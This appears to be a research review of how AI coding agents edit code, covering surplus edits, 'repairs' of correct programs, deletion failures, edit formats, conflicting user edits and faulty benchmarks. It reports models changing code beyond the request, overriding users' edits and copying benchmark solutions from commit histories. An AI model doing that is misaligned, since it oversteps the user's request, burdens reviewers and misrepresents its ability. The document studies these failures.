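Much of this is arguably good work. A function that checks its input is arguably better than one that doesn't, and the reference patch is only the smallest repair, not the best one. The request may also have encouraged additions. It ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function", and "complete" could reasonably imply that something was missing.

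Zhu and colleagues tested part of this objection with a blinded audit of 100 working repairs that had a high excess. The annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes, and could not decide about the other 4. So the measure sometimes penalises a repair for being different, but not usually. However, only one person judged the repairs, and all of them were large rewrites. Alternative fixes may well be more common among repairs with a small excess.

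The audit also doesn't show whether the unnecessary edits were welcome. Some probably were, but the person who asked for a bug fix now has to decide whether to keep each one, and has to notice the bad ones. The most valuable improvements, repairs of bugs nobody knew about, seem to be rare. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a hand inspection of repairs that passed their tests but contained surplus edits. Only 1.9% scored low because they fixed a real fault in the reference solution, while about two thirds had changed code that was already correct.

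### Which edited lines did the work

Excess distance compares the sizes of two edits, but it doesn't show which changed lines repaired the bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* measures this with edit precision, the share of edited lines that were necessary, and bug recall, the share of bugs the model repaired.

The benchmark uses AI models to plant one to four bugs in a working program, at least three lines apart, and records the correct edit for each. It scores a model's repair one bug at a time, applying the model's edit at that bug and the recorded correct edits at the others, then running the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for that bug. The benchmark then searches for the smallest part of the model's edit that still fixes the bug and counts those lines as necessary. For a one-line bug, it counts up to three lines as necessary, so that a slightly longer fix doesn't lose points.

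Suppose a model fixes two one-line bugs in a program but edits ten lines. If only two of those edits were needed, precision is 2/10, or 20%. Recall is 100% because both bugs are fixed, and the program would pass all its tests.

Nine models were told to make minimal edits while trying to fix 5,751 programs with single-line bugs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests on 79.0% of the programs with a precision of 45.0%, and GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1% with a precision of 39.7%, so more than half of the lines these two models edited were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7%, but with a precision of 71.8%. These scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary mix of bugs, because the researchers had removed 1,838 easy programs on which at least seven of the nine models were perfect.

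When models could revise their repairs up to three times, with or without seeing the tests and error messages, their repairs passed the tests more often, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also had the tests and error messages and reached about 50% precision. The models seem to have responded to failed tests by rewriting more. Programmers with over five years of Python experience also rated how targeted the patches were. Their ratings correlated with the precision score at 0.72, which is good but leaves room for disagreement about individual patches.

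### Repairing code that isn't broken

The extreme case of over-editing is "repairing" a program that has no bug, which Zhan and colleagues call bug hallucination. When they tested the four leading models on correct programs, GPT-5.6 Sol left about half unchanged, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 40%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 31%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed nearly four out of five, and 17.9% of the programs it returned failed their tests.

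Much of this comes from the wording of the request. When the models were instead asked to check for a bug and return the code unchanged if there was none, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left 74% of the programs unchanged, and the share that failed their tests fell from 21.5% to 10.0%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also improved, but still changed about half of the programs. Asking an agent to check for a suspected bug may therefore be safer than asking it to fix the bug.

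Zhan and colleagues argue that training is the root cause of needless edits. Developers of coding models commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that earn a high automatic score, called the reward. If the reward depends only on passing tests, it doesn't penalize needless edits. The programs used in training also usually all contain a bug, so the model is never trained on a case where the right answer is to change nothing. In their experiment with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this kind of training reduced the share of correct programs that the model left unchanged from 30.6% to 19.3%.

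The evidence that training makes edits larger is weaker. The average edit grew from about 4 lines to 8 during training, but on new programs the trained model edited slightly fewer lines than the original, 13.8 against 15.3. The same happened with a 9-billion-parameter model. Precision, however, fell at every model size. Rewarding only test results seems to make edits less precise, but these models already over-edited before the experiment.

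### Editing another model's code

Teams often use several models, so an agent may edit code that a different model wrote. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. They collected functions from public Rust projects and had five models write their own versions, which had to pass the project's tests. Each model then made the same requested change to its own version and to the other models' versions.

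To compare tasks of different sizes, they scaled the size of each edit from 0 (the smallest edit any of the five models made on that task) to 1 (the largest). Four of the models have open weights, which gives 16 pairings of an open model with another model's code. In 14 of them, the open model made larger edits to the other model's code than to its own, by up to 0.14, and in 7 of them the difference was statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, showed no such pattern.

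A typical surplus edit was a renamed variable, as when Olmo3 7B changed `tmp_dir` to `td` in a function written by Qwen. The rename is harmless in itself, but the reviewer has to check every line where the name appears. The differences are modest, though, and the comparison includes edits that failed their tests. The study also included none of the large closed models that many professional teams use. At most, the results suggest that switching between models adds a little to an existing problem.

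### Asking for smaller edits

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to change less. Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Averaged over the 50 settings, excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the share of tasks passed rose by 2.3 points, from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess distance fell in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. The higher pass rate is somewhat surprising, since the restriction could easily have made the task harder. Perhaps a model that keeps more of a nearly correct function has fewer chances to break it.

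Firmer wording reduced the excess further in a test on one model, Qwen3-14B. The excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the added clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three edited lines. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%. A three-line limit suits these tasks because no repair needs more than two lines, but on real work it could force an agent to leave a fix unfinished.

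Models still differ when asked to keep their edits minimal. With the extra clause in its prompt, GPT-5.5 made about twice as much excess change as Claude Opus 4.7 did without it. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 percentage points when the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits, so its good score depended largely on the instruction. GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20% under the same change.

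Zhong and colleagues tested a strict prompt only on Olmo3 7B, a small model that passed all the tests on no more than a quarter of the tasks. The prompt didn't reliably shrink the model's edits, and they concluded that prompts can't solve the problem. But this model may be poor at following instructions. The results from Zhu and colleagues cover far more models, so they are the better guide for short functions.

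More reasoning does not reliably reduce excess editing. Zhu and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning. Under the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models. But it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. With the preservation clause, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2 edit more.

Larger models don't reliably edit less either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally repaired more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion.

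### Training for small edits

Several groups have instead tried to make restraint the model's default. Zhu and colleagues compared four methods on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the known smallest repairs. A variant has it copy the smallest working repairs from among its own attempts. Preference training shows it pairs of its own working repairs and teaches it to favour the smaller one. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a working repair was 0.1 minus its excess distance. These are the results with exactly one planted bug per program:

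| Training | Tasks passed | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Supervised, smallest repairs | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| Supervised, own smallest attempts | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| Preference training | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 0.024 |

Training a model to copy the smallest repairs produced tiny edits that mostly didn't work. In the main experiment, the model trained this way fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds it had practised on but only 46% of other kinds. It seems to have memorised the planted bugs. It also got worse at ordinary programming, with its score on a separate coding test falling from 32.6% to 17.7%, whereas reinforcement learning left that score roughly unchanged.

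The reward gives a failed repair −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than one that doesn't work. This did no visible harm in the experiment, where the model passed as many tasks as before. It could matter for harder bugs, if the only working repair a model can find has an excess that high.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reward a model for correct repairs that change little. The model first produces varied buggy programs and then learns to repair them. They report gains of up to 31.4% on a score that combines correctness with the size of the edit.

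Zhan and colleagues object to rewarding small size as such, because size has little to do with whether a repair works. The correlation between making a smaller edit and passing the tests was only about 0.13 in their data. Their own method, PreciseCoder, uses the two scores from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. It combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1, and gives the test result twice as much weight:

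**reward = ⅔ × tests passed (0 or 1) + ⅓ × F1**

If a repair passes its tests with 20% precision, its recall counts as 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.33, and its reward is 0.78. The same repair without surplus lines would score 1, and a failed repair can score at most 0.33. The training rescales the two parts of the reward before adding them, but the weights still keep every working repair above every failed one. A repair that fixes one of two bugs also gets some reward, which it wouldn't if the reward were based only on tests.

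The results for the largest model they trained, Qwen3.6-27B, were:

| Reward | Tasks passed | Edit precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 |
| Tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 |
| Tests and edit size (Ke and colleagues' method) | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 |
| PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 86.1% of the same tasks, with 61.5% precision and 4.1 edited lines. So precise editing seems to be partly a habit that training can instil, not just a by-product of skill. The case against rewarding small edits is less clear. Smaller models trained with Ke and colleagues' method passed fewer tasks than those trained on tests alone (59.3% against 63.9% at 9 billion parameters), but at 27 billion there was no such drop, and the method's results were close to PreciseCoder's.

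PreciseCoder also reduced bug hallucination, although its training included no correct programs. The 27-billion-parameter model left 45.8% of correct programs unchanged, up from 31.1%. Some of this improvement may be accidental. The 9-billion-parameter version reached its reasoning limit on 99% of the correct programs while still proposing and rejecting bugs, and it nearly always changed the code on the few where it stopped earlier. When Zhan and colleagues instead added correct programs to test-only training, models left more than 70% of correct programs unchanged but passed fewer of the tasks that did contain a bug.

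Training a model to make small edits can teach it to change too little. Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplied test results by closeness to the original code. Its edits shrank by about half or more, and it passed slightly more tasks on code written by other models. But it returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged, and it often failed to update a renamed identifier everywhere it was needed. For some teams that would be worse than surplus edits, because a missing change doesn't show up in the diff the way an extra line does.

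### From short functions to real repositories

In most of these experiments, unlike in an agent's daily work, the functions are short, the bugs are artificial, and the model is given the faulty function instead of having to find it. In the Singapore study, the model also returned the whole function in one answer, whereas an agent can edit single lines. Excess distance also depends on the length of the code. Adding 100 tokens of input checks to a 100-token function gives a distance of 0.5. The same addition to a 3,000-token file gives 0.03, although the reviewer still has the same 100 tokens to read.

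*Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes 484 harder programs with bugs that span several lines. Nearly half of the programs come from repository files of 110 to 1,222 lines. The differences between models persisted on these programs. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower pass rate, 75.8%, but a higher precision, 77.8%. However, these bugs are still artificial.

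Goel and colleagues provide the best evidence on real repositories, and they also tested models too new for the Singapore study. They applied the same check to the agents' patches and the developers' own, counting a block of neighbouring changed lines as unneeded if the task's tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. Counting only code, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Claude Opus 5.5 had 10%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had 11% each. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the most, at 23.5%. OpenAI's models rewrote a lot in the short functions but don't stand out here. They may have improved, or working as agents may have made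 their edits more local.

Benchmark tests are incomplete, so a block of code can belong to the fix even if the tests pass without it. To check 3,559 apparently unneeded blocks, Goel and colleagues had an AI model write small programs that compared three versions of the code: the agent's patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. In 35.5% of cases the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, which suggests that the block was useful. In 44.6% it behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had changed something that the developer had left alone. Only 11.5% of the blocks made no difference to behaviour in any comparison, so a reviewer can't safely skip code just because the tests pass without it.

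When useful blocks count as needed, the comparison reverses, with 7.5% unneeded code for agents and 3.0% for developers. But this standard favours the developers, because it defines correct behaviour by their patches. If any block that changes behaviour counts as needed, agents again have slightly less unneeded code than developers. Which comparison matters depends on whether the developer's patch is the right standard, and nobody has yet asked reviewers which blocks they would remove.

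The study covers only successful patches, mostly from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and its authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Larger tasks seem to lead to more unneeded code. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in five programming languages, about 20% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, about the same share as for developers. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

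Remedies also work less well in repositories. Goel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which asking for minimal patches barely helped there. Training may carry over better than such requests. When Zhan and colleagues tried PreciseCoder on SWE-bench Verified, the 27-billion-parameter model's successful patches changed 42% more lines than the reference patches, down from 62% before training, and the model solved slightly more tasks.

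Another option is to clean up the patch afterwards. Goel and colleagues asked each model to justify every part of its finished diff and drop whatever it couldn't justify. This removed 35.5% of the unneeded code, but about a third of the blocks the models dropped were needed, and 1.8% of the patches broke. An automatic method removed every block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. It removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about one patch in nine no longer solved the task.

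## Whether agents carry out small requested edits

Besides looking for needless edits, a reviewer has to check that the requested edit is complete and in the right place. Given short functions with a planted bug, the best models now repair about nine in ten. Models have done worse on real requests, which are vaguer and involve longer files. It is hard to tell how much worse, because many of the tests that score this work are faulty.

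### Simple bugs, then and now

An early worry was that language models would write small bugs because they had learned from code that contained them. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested this on Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot. "Simple, stupid bugs" are mistakes within a single statement, such as a wrong operator. The researchers took bugs that programmers had fixed, gave Codex the code leading up to each one, and let it continue. Codex reproduced the buggy line word for word up to twice as often as the corrected line.

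Codex was completing code it couldn't run or test, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. Later studies have mostly measured whether models can repair small bugs on request. *Hashline vs Replace*, by the developer nwyin, reports a small test in which Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95% of 20 planted bugs in Python, 80% in TypeScript and 95% in Rust, with one attempt at each. But a model that repairs a bug when told about it may still write the same bug in new code, and these tests don't measure how often that happens.

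### Requests from real developers

Benchmarks with planted bugs usually include a clear description of the fault, which developers often don't give. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *EDIT-Bench*, a set of 545 problems, from requests that developers made during their own work. They collected the requests through a free extension they offered for VS Code, a widely used code editor. The user highlights some code, types an instruction, and chooses between two models' rewrites.

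Chi and colleagues built EDIT-Bench from 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted. They kept the edits in Python and JavaScript and dropped near-duplicates and trivial requests, such as adding a single parameter to a function. That left about 470, and five programmers managed to write tests for 109 of them. The benchmark's 545 problems are these 109, each in five human languages. Because EDIT-Bench leaves out trivial requests, its scores probably understate how well models do on the smallest edits.

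Many of the instructions make no sense without the code. One is just the word "remove", with nothing highlighted. The file has two broken functions for removing parts of a graph, and the right response is to fix them. The problems that most models failed had much shorter instructions than the others.

Highlighting code narrows what the user means. The median highlight was 138 tokens long, in files of about 4,500. When Chi and colleagues added the highlighted code to the prompt, five of seven models solved more problems, but the largest gain was 3.5 percentage points, and o3-mini lost 3.7. Also adding the cursor position helped some models and hurt others. Most of these differences amount to three or four of the 109 distinct problems, so they could easily be due to chance. The exception is GLM-4.6, which fell from 56.5% to 44.8% with the cursor position.

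The best model was Claude Sonnet 4, at 64.8%. As of January 2026, Chi and colleagues' leaderboard also listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 59.8% and GPT-5 at 49.3%, but no model released in 2026. Today's models would presumably do better. On average, models did best at fixing bugs (52.2%) and worst at adding features (39.6%). GPT-5's failures included simple ones, such as wrong indentation and missed edge cases.

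### Faults in the edit benchmarks

Flaws in the benchmark cause some of those failures. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, searched a catalogue of 180 code benchmarks and found only two that test general editing with instructions written by people: EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit. CanItEdit, from *Can It Edit?*, has 105 handmade Python problems, each with a detailed instruction and a terse one.

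EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit don't look much like everyday programming. Over 90% of the problems are in Python, which accounts for 20% to 30% of real AI-assisted coding, and none are in TypeScript, the most used language on GitHub. Work on servers and user interfaces makes up 46% of real AI-assisted editing, but 24% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit. Both benchmarks also lack documentation changes, build changes and routine maintenance. These comparisons are rough, because an AI model sorted the problems into categories and the real-world figures come from code completions and pull requests.

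EDIT-Bench's tests are also thin. A typical problem has four tests, which run only 40% of the statements in the file. In one problem, the model has to add dropout layers, which switch off random parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them, change the size of the network's filters by mistake, and still pass. CanItEdit's tests are stronger. A typical problem has 13 tests, which run nearly every line. CanItEdit's makers also checked that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code.

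Other EDIT-Bench tests reject correct code. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited a version with 108 distinct problems, including 15 that none of the 40 models had solved. They traced 11 of those 15 to faults in the benchmark. One test used 5 instead of 7 as the value of 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², so seven models that gave the right answer failed. Another rejected Python's recommended way to log an error because it checked the code for one particular piece of text.

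The other four unsolved problems show real weaknesses in the models. In one, the models had to make code asynchronous, so that the program could do other work while waiting for a reply. Ten of the 12 strongest models added the syntax but left in a network call that still makes the whole program wait. In another, five of the 12 removed an existing `print_table` method when asked to add a `save_table` method.

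If 11 of the 108 problems are impossible, a perfect model would score 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72, which is 67% of all the problems and 74% of the remaining 97. Excluding the impossible problems raises the model's score, but nobody has made the opposite correction, for bad edits that pass because the tests are thin.

### How an edit reaches the file

An agent's software has to turn the model's text into a change in a file. With a whole-file rewrite, the model writes out the entire file again, including the unchanged parts. The edit can't land in the wrong place, but *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes this method as costly and error-prone for long files. With search-and-replace, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new text. With a line-numbered edit, it gives the numbers of the lines to replace. The standard diff format combines line numbers with a few unchanged lines around the edit,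 called context.

A correct idea can go wrong at this step. Suppose the shop's code has two similar functions, and the agent wants to change `<` to `<=` in the second:

```python
12  def refunds_in_period(items, start, end):
13      return [x for x in items if start <= x.date < end]
14
15  def invoices_in_period(items, start, end):
16      return [x for x in items if start <= x.date < end]
```

With search-and-replace, the agent might quote line 16 as the text to find, but that text also appears on line 13. If the tool checks for multiple matches, it reports an error and the agent can try again with more of the surrounding code. If it just takes the first match, it changes the refund code instead and leaves the invoice error in place.

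Now suppose the agent asks to replace line 16, but somebody has added an import at the top of the file since the agent read it. Everything has moved down by one line, so the edit overwrites the line that begins the invoice function:

```python
13  def refunds_in_period(items, start, end):
14      return [x for x in items if start <= x.date < end]
15
16      return [x for x in items if start <= x.date <= end]
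17      return [x for x in items if start <= x.date < end]
```

The edited code is still valid Python, so the edit produces no error. Refunds work as before, but lines 16 and 17 never run and `invoices_in_period` no longer exists. Any test that calls that function will fail.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often this happens under controlled conditions. The experiment used 640 correct edits to 224 Python files, and changed each file's indentation or shifted its lines before applying the edit:

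| How the tool finds the place | Edit applied correctly | Edit applied wrongly, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the search text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff with context lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers alone | 0% | 99.1% |

The remaining edits failed with an error, which an agent can respond to. The search tools did well partly because they refused any text that matched in several places. When Althoubi had the exact search take the first match, 2% of its edits went to the wrong place. Searching for the closest match was much riskier for changes in two or more places, and applied 39% of them wrongly.

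These figures show what happens once a file has changed, not how often files change or how often real agents make such mistakes. Repeated text seems to be common, though. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) automatically converted 97 known correct edits into search-and-replace form, and 11 failed, all because the search text appeared more than once.

### How much the edit format matters

The format also affects how often a model gets the edit right. In *To Diff or Not to Diff*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on each format. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model passed 57% of the tasks with whole-file rewrites and 54% with diffs that located each edit by the surrounding text. With diffs that depended on line numbers, it passed between 14% and 38%. However, the researchers' tool applied those diffs by line number alone. An ordinary patch program also checks the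 position against the surrounding lines, and might have applied some of the failed edits correctly.

The differences are smaller in studies of larger models. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that whole-file rewrites and search-and-replace did about equally well, and standard diffs did slightly worse. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that search-and-replace was the best format overall, especially for larger models.

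A capable model can still fail most small edits when the edit format is unfamiliar. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, _can1357 (2026) planted small bugs in files from React, a JavaScript library, and tested 16 models with three editing tools. Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded on 6.7% of the tasks with a patch format designed for OpenAI's models, and on 68.3% with a new format called hashline. Hashline labels each line with a short code calculated from its content. The model refers to lines by these labels, and the tool rejects the edit if a line has changed since the model read it.

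When nwyin compared hashline with search-and-replace in three languages, neither was clearly better, and the choice of model mattered more than the format. Gemini 3 Flash did much worse with hashline in Python (70% against 95%) but slightly better in TypeScript (85% against 80%). With 20 tasks per language, only the Python difference is large enough to take seriously. The results of the two tests are compatible, because the largest gains in the first came from replacing a patch format that many models handle badly.

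Explanations of why search-and-replace fails also differ. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) attributes the failures to frequent mismatches in spacing and formatting. But only one of the 20 failed edits that nwyin examined had a spacing error. In about eight, the model had copied line numbers into the search text, and in about 11 it had searched for code that wasn't in the file.

Newer models can have trouble too. In July 2026 the programmer Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote a correct edit in a third-party tool and then added nonsense at the end. This happened about 20% of the time in one user's session and stopped when the tool enforced its input format strictly.

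Most of these failures never reach a reviewer because the tool rejects the edit and the agent tries again, which takes extra time and computing. The few edits that matter for review go to the wrong place without an error. They appear in the diff, but a reviewer who expects to see `<` become `<=` may not notice that the change is in the refunds function.

### Code that should have gone

Some requests are to take code out. Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove an old 5% discount, and the agent does this:

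```diff
-    total = total * 0.95
+    if not new_pricing:
+        total = total * 0.95
```

The discount is now conditional, but it is still in the code. A test that switches on the new pricing will pass, and the next programmer has to work out whether anyone still needs the old rule.

In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 1,703 successful patches that five agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified in 2025. In 29% of them, the agent kept some code that the developer's own fix had removed, and added a condition or a way around it. However, nobody had told these agents to delete anything, and keeping the code may sometimes be a valid solution.

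CanItDelete is a set of 200 tasks, taken from real commits, that require only deleting code. The model gets the complete file and a short request. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79% of the tasks correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 74%. The weakest of the 12 models, Qwen3-30B, got 18%.

When the best models failed, they usually deleted too little or too much code rather than adding a condition. Claude Opus 4.8 deleted too little in about 40% of its failures and too much in 31%, while in only 12% it kept the code and added something. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted too much in 56% of its failures. Partial deletions are hard for a reviewer to spot because the leftover code may be far from any line in the diff.

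The failure rate of one in five overstates how often models fail at everyday deletions, because Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the hardest 200 tasks from 79,074 candidates, all requiring deletions in at least three separate places. Telling models not to use workarounds changed their success rates by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding exactly where each deletion should start and end. Giving models the exact lines to delete raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate to 97.7%, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only to 80.5%, because it still deleted other code or added some.

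Ordinary tests rarely check that code has been removed. Ebrahimi and colleagues added such checks to 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's fix. Across four recent models, 63.2% of attempts passed the original tests, and 41.9% passed with the new checks added. Some of the failing patches may still work correctly, since the checks required the developer's deletion as well as the right behaviour.

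Training on deletion examples may help. When the researchers made such examples 0.7% of a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, the model's score rose from 6.5% to 13.7% on CanItDelete and from 25.4% to 30.7% on SWE-bench Verified. But the model also became more likely to delete too much.

### When the user edits the code too

People often change the code while an agent is working on it. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed a public collection of real coding sessions and found that users had changed the code in 59% of them. These changes can make line numbers out of date and leave the agent with code that contradicts its task.

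To test the second problem, the researchers gave nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the relevant code, the software made a small edit there, about seven lines long on average, that conflicted with the task. A message told the agent that the edit came from the user. The software could do this up to three times per task. These are the results for six of the models:

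| Model | Solved without user edits | Solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The nine models lost an average of 7.7 points. Small user edits that fitted the task made almost no difference to the seven models tested with them, so interruption alone doesn't explain the loss. The two strongest models lost little on these tasks, but on 25 longer tasks from DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8.

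Tan and colleagues examined runs where the model failed a task with the conflicting edits but had solved it without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still in place at the end. The study counts this as a failure, but the agent may have been following the user's wishes. If a user makes the same edit three times and says so, an agent might reasonably conclude that the user wants it. Often the best response would be to ask, but a score based only on the final code gives no credit for a good question.

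Other failures are more clearly the agent's fault. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures, but in 37.9% it replaced the code with something that was also wrong. This leaves the reviewer with a mistake in code that the user had just been working on and may believe is still their own.

### Bad edits that pass and good edits that fail

Weak tests inflate scores and over-strict tests lower them, and both are common in larger benchmarks too. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which come from real software projects and are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

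OpenAI first used an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The reviewers didn't examine the other 445 tasks, so they could have missed faults there. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

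There were four kinds of fault. Some tests require details that the request never mentioned, such as a particular way of building the feature. Some requests leave out a requirement that the hidden tests check, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Any of these three faults can make a good edit fail. The fourth fault, tests that cover too little of the feature, lets an incomplete edit pass. The engineers found this fourth fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

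The two kinds of error don't simply cancel out. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% would include at least 10 points from broken tasks. Tests that check too little could account for much of this. Models may also have guessed the missing requirements or seen the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

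SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning its tasks or solutions may have been in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead but has since withdrawn that advice.

Comparisons on the same tasks are safer than absolute scores, because a faulty test usually affects both scores. The fall from 63.2% to 41.9% in the deletion experiment, for example, comes from scoring the same patches twice. But contamination can distort comparisons too. In *SWE-Touch*, a model that had memorized the original fix would more easily reject a user's conflicting edit, so the strongest models' small losses may overstate their robustness on unfamiliar code.

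## What happens when developers test agents' work

The maintainers of a project, the people responsible for its code, may reject a patch even if it passes a benchmark's tests. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has asked maintainers to judge agents' patches and timed developers working with and without AI. Other researchers have planted errors in AI-written code and counted how many of the errors people found.

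### Blind review by maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing which patches came from AI. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one works on Sphinx, which builds documentation; and one works on pytest, which runs tests. Five models wrote the AI patches while attempting 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

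The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. As allowances for the agents, METR removed stray debugging files beforehand and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The study therefore provides little evidence about leftover files. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. This seems fair, since the maintainers found a valid patch among the failures on only one of 27 tasks.

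Maintainers also disagree with each other, and with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as the top of the scale:

**adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68**

To allow for maintainers' own inconsistency, the adjustment divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its patches on 24%, the gap is 36 points. The adjustment raises the 24% to 35% and narrows the gap to 25 points. The actual average gap was similar, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

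The adjustment assumes that inconsistency hurts good AI patches as much as it hurts good human ones, which nobody has checked. It also depends on only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true human rate were 55%, the model in the second example would have an adjusted score of 44%, and the gap would be 16 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap probably wouldn't disappear.

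The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could mean that its code is harder for agents or just that this maintainer is strict.

METR also compared the two standards by task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but an even chance of meeting the maintainers' standard only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. The exact lengths are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. It appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but by only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only the models that led the field on release.

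### Which rejections were minor errors

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed at their core task, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted on only slightly more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many had only quality problems where the older model's would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

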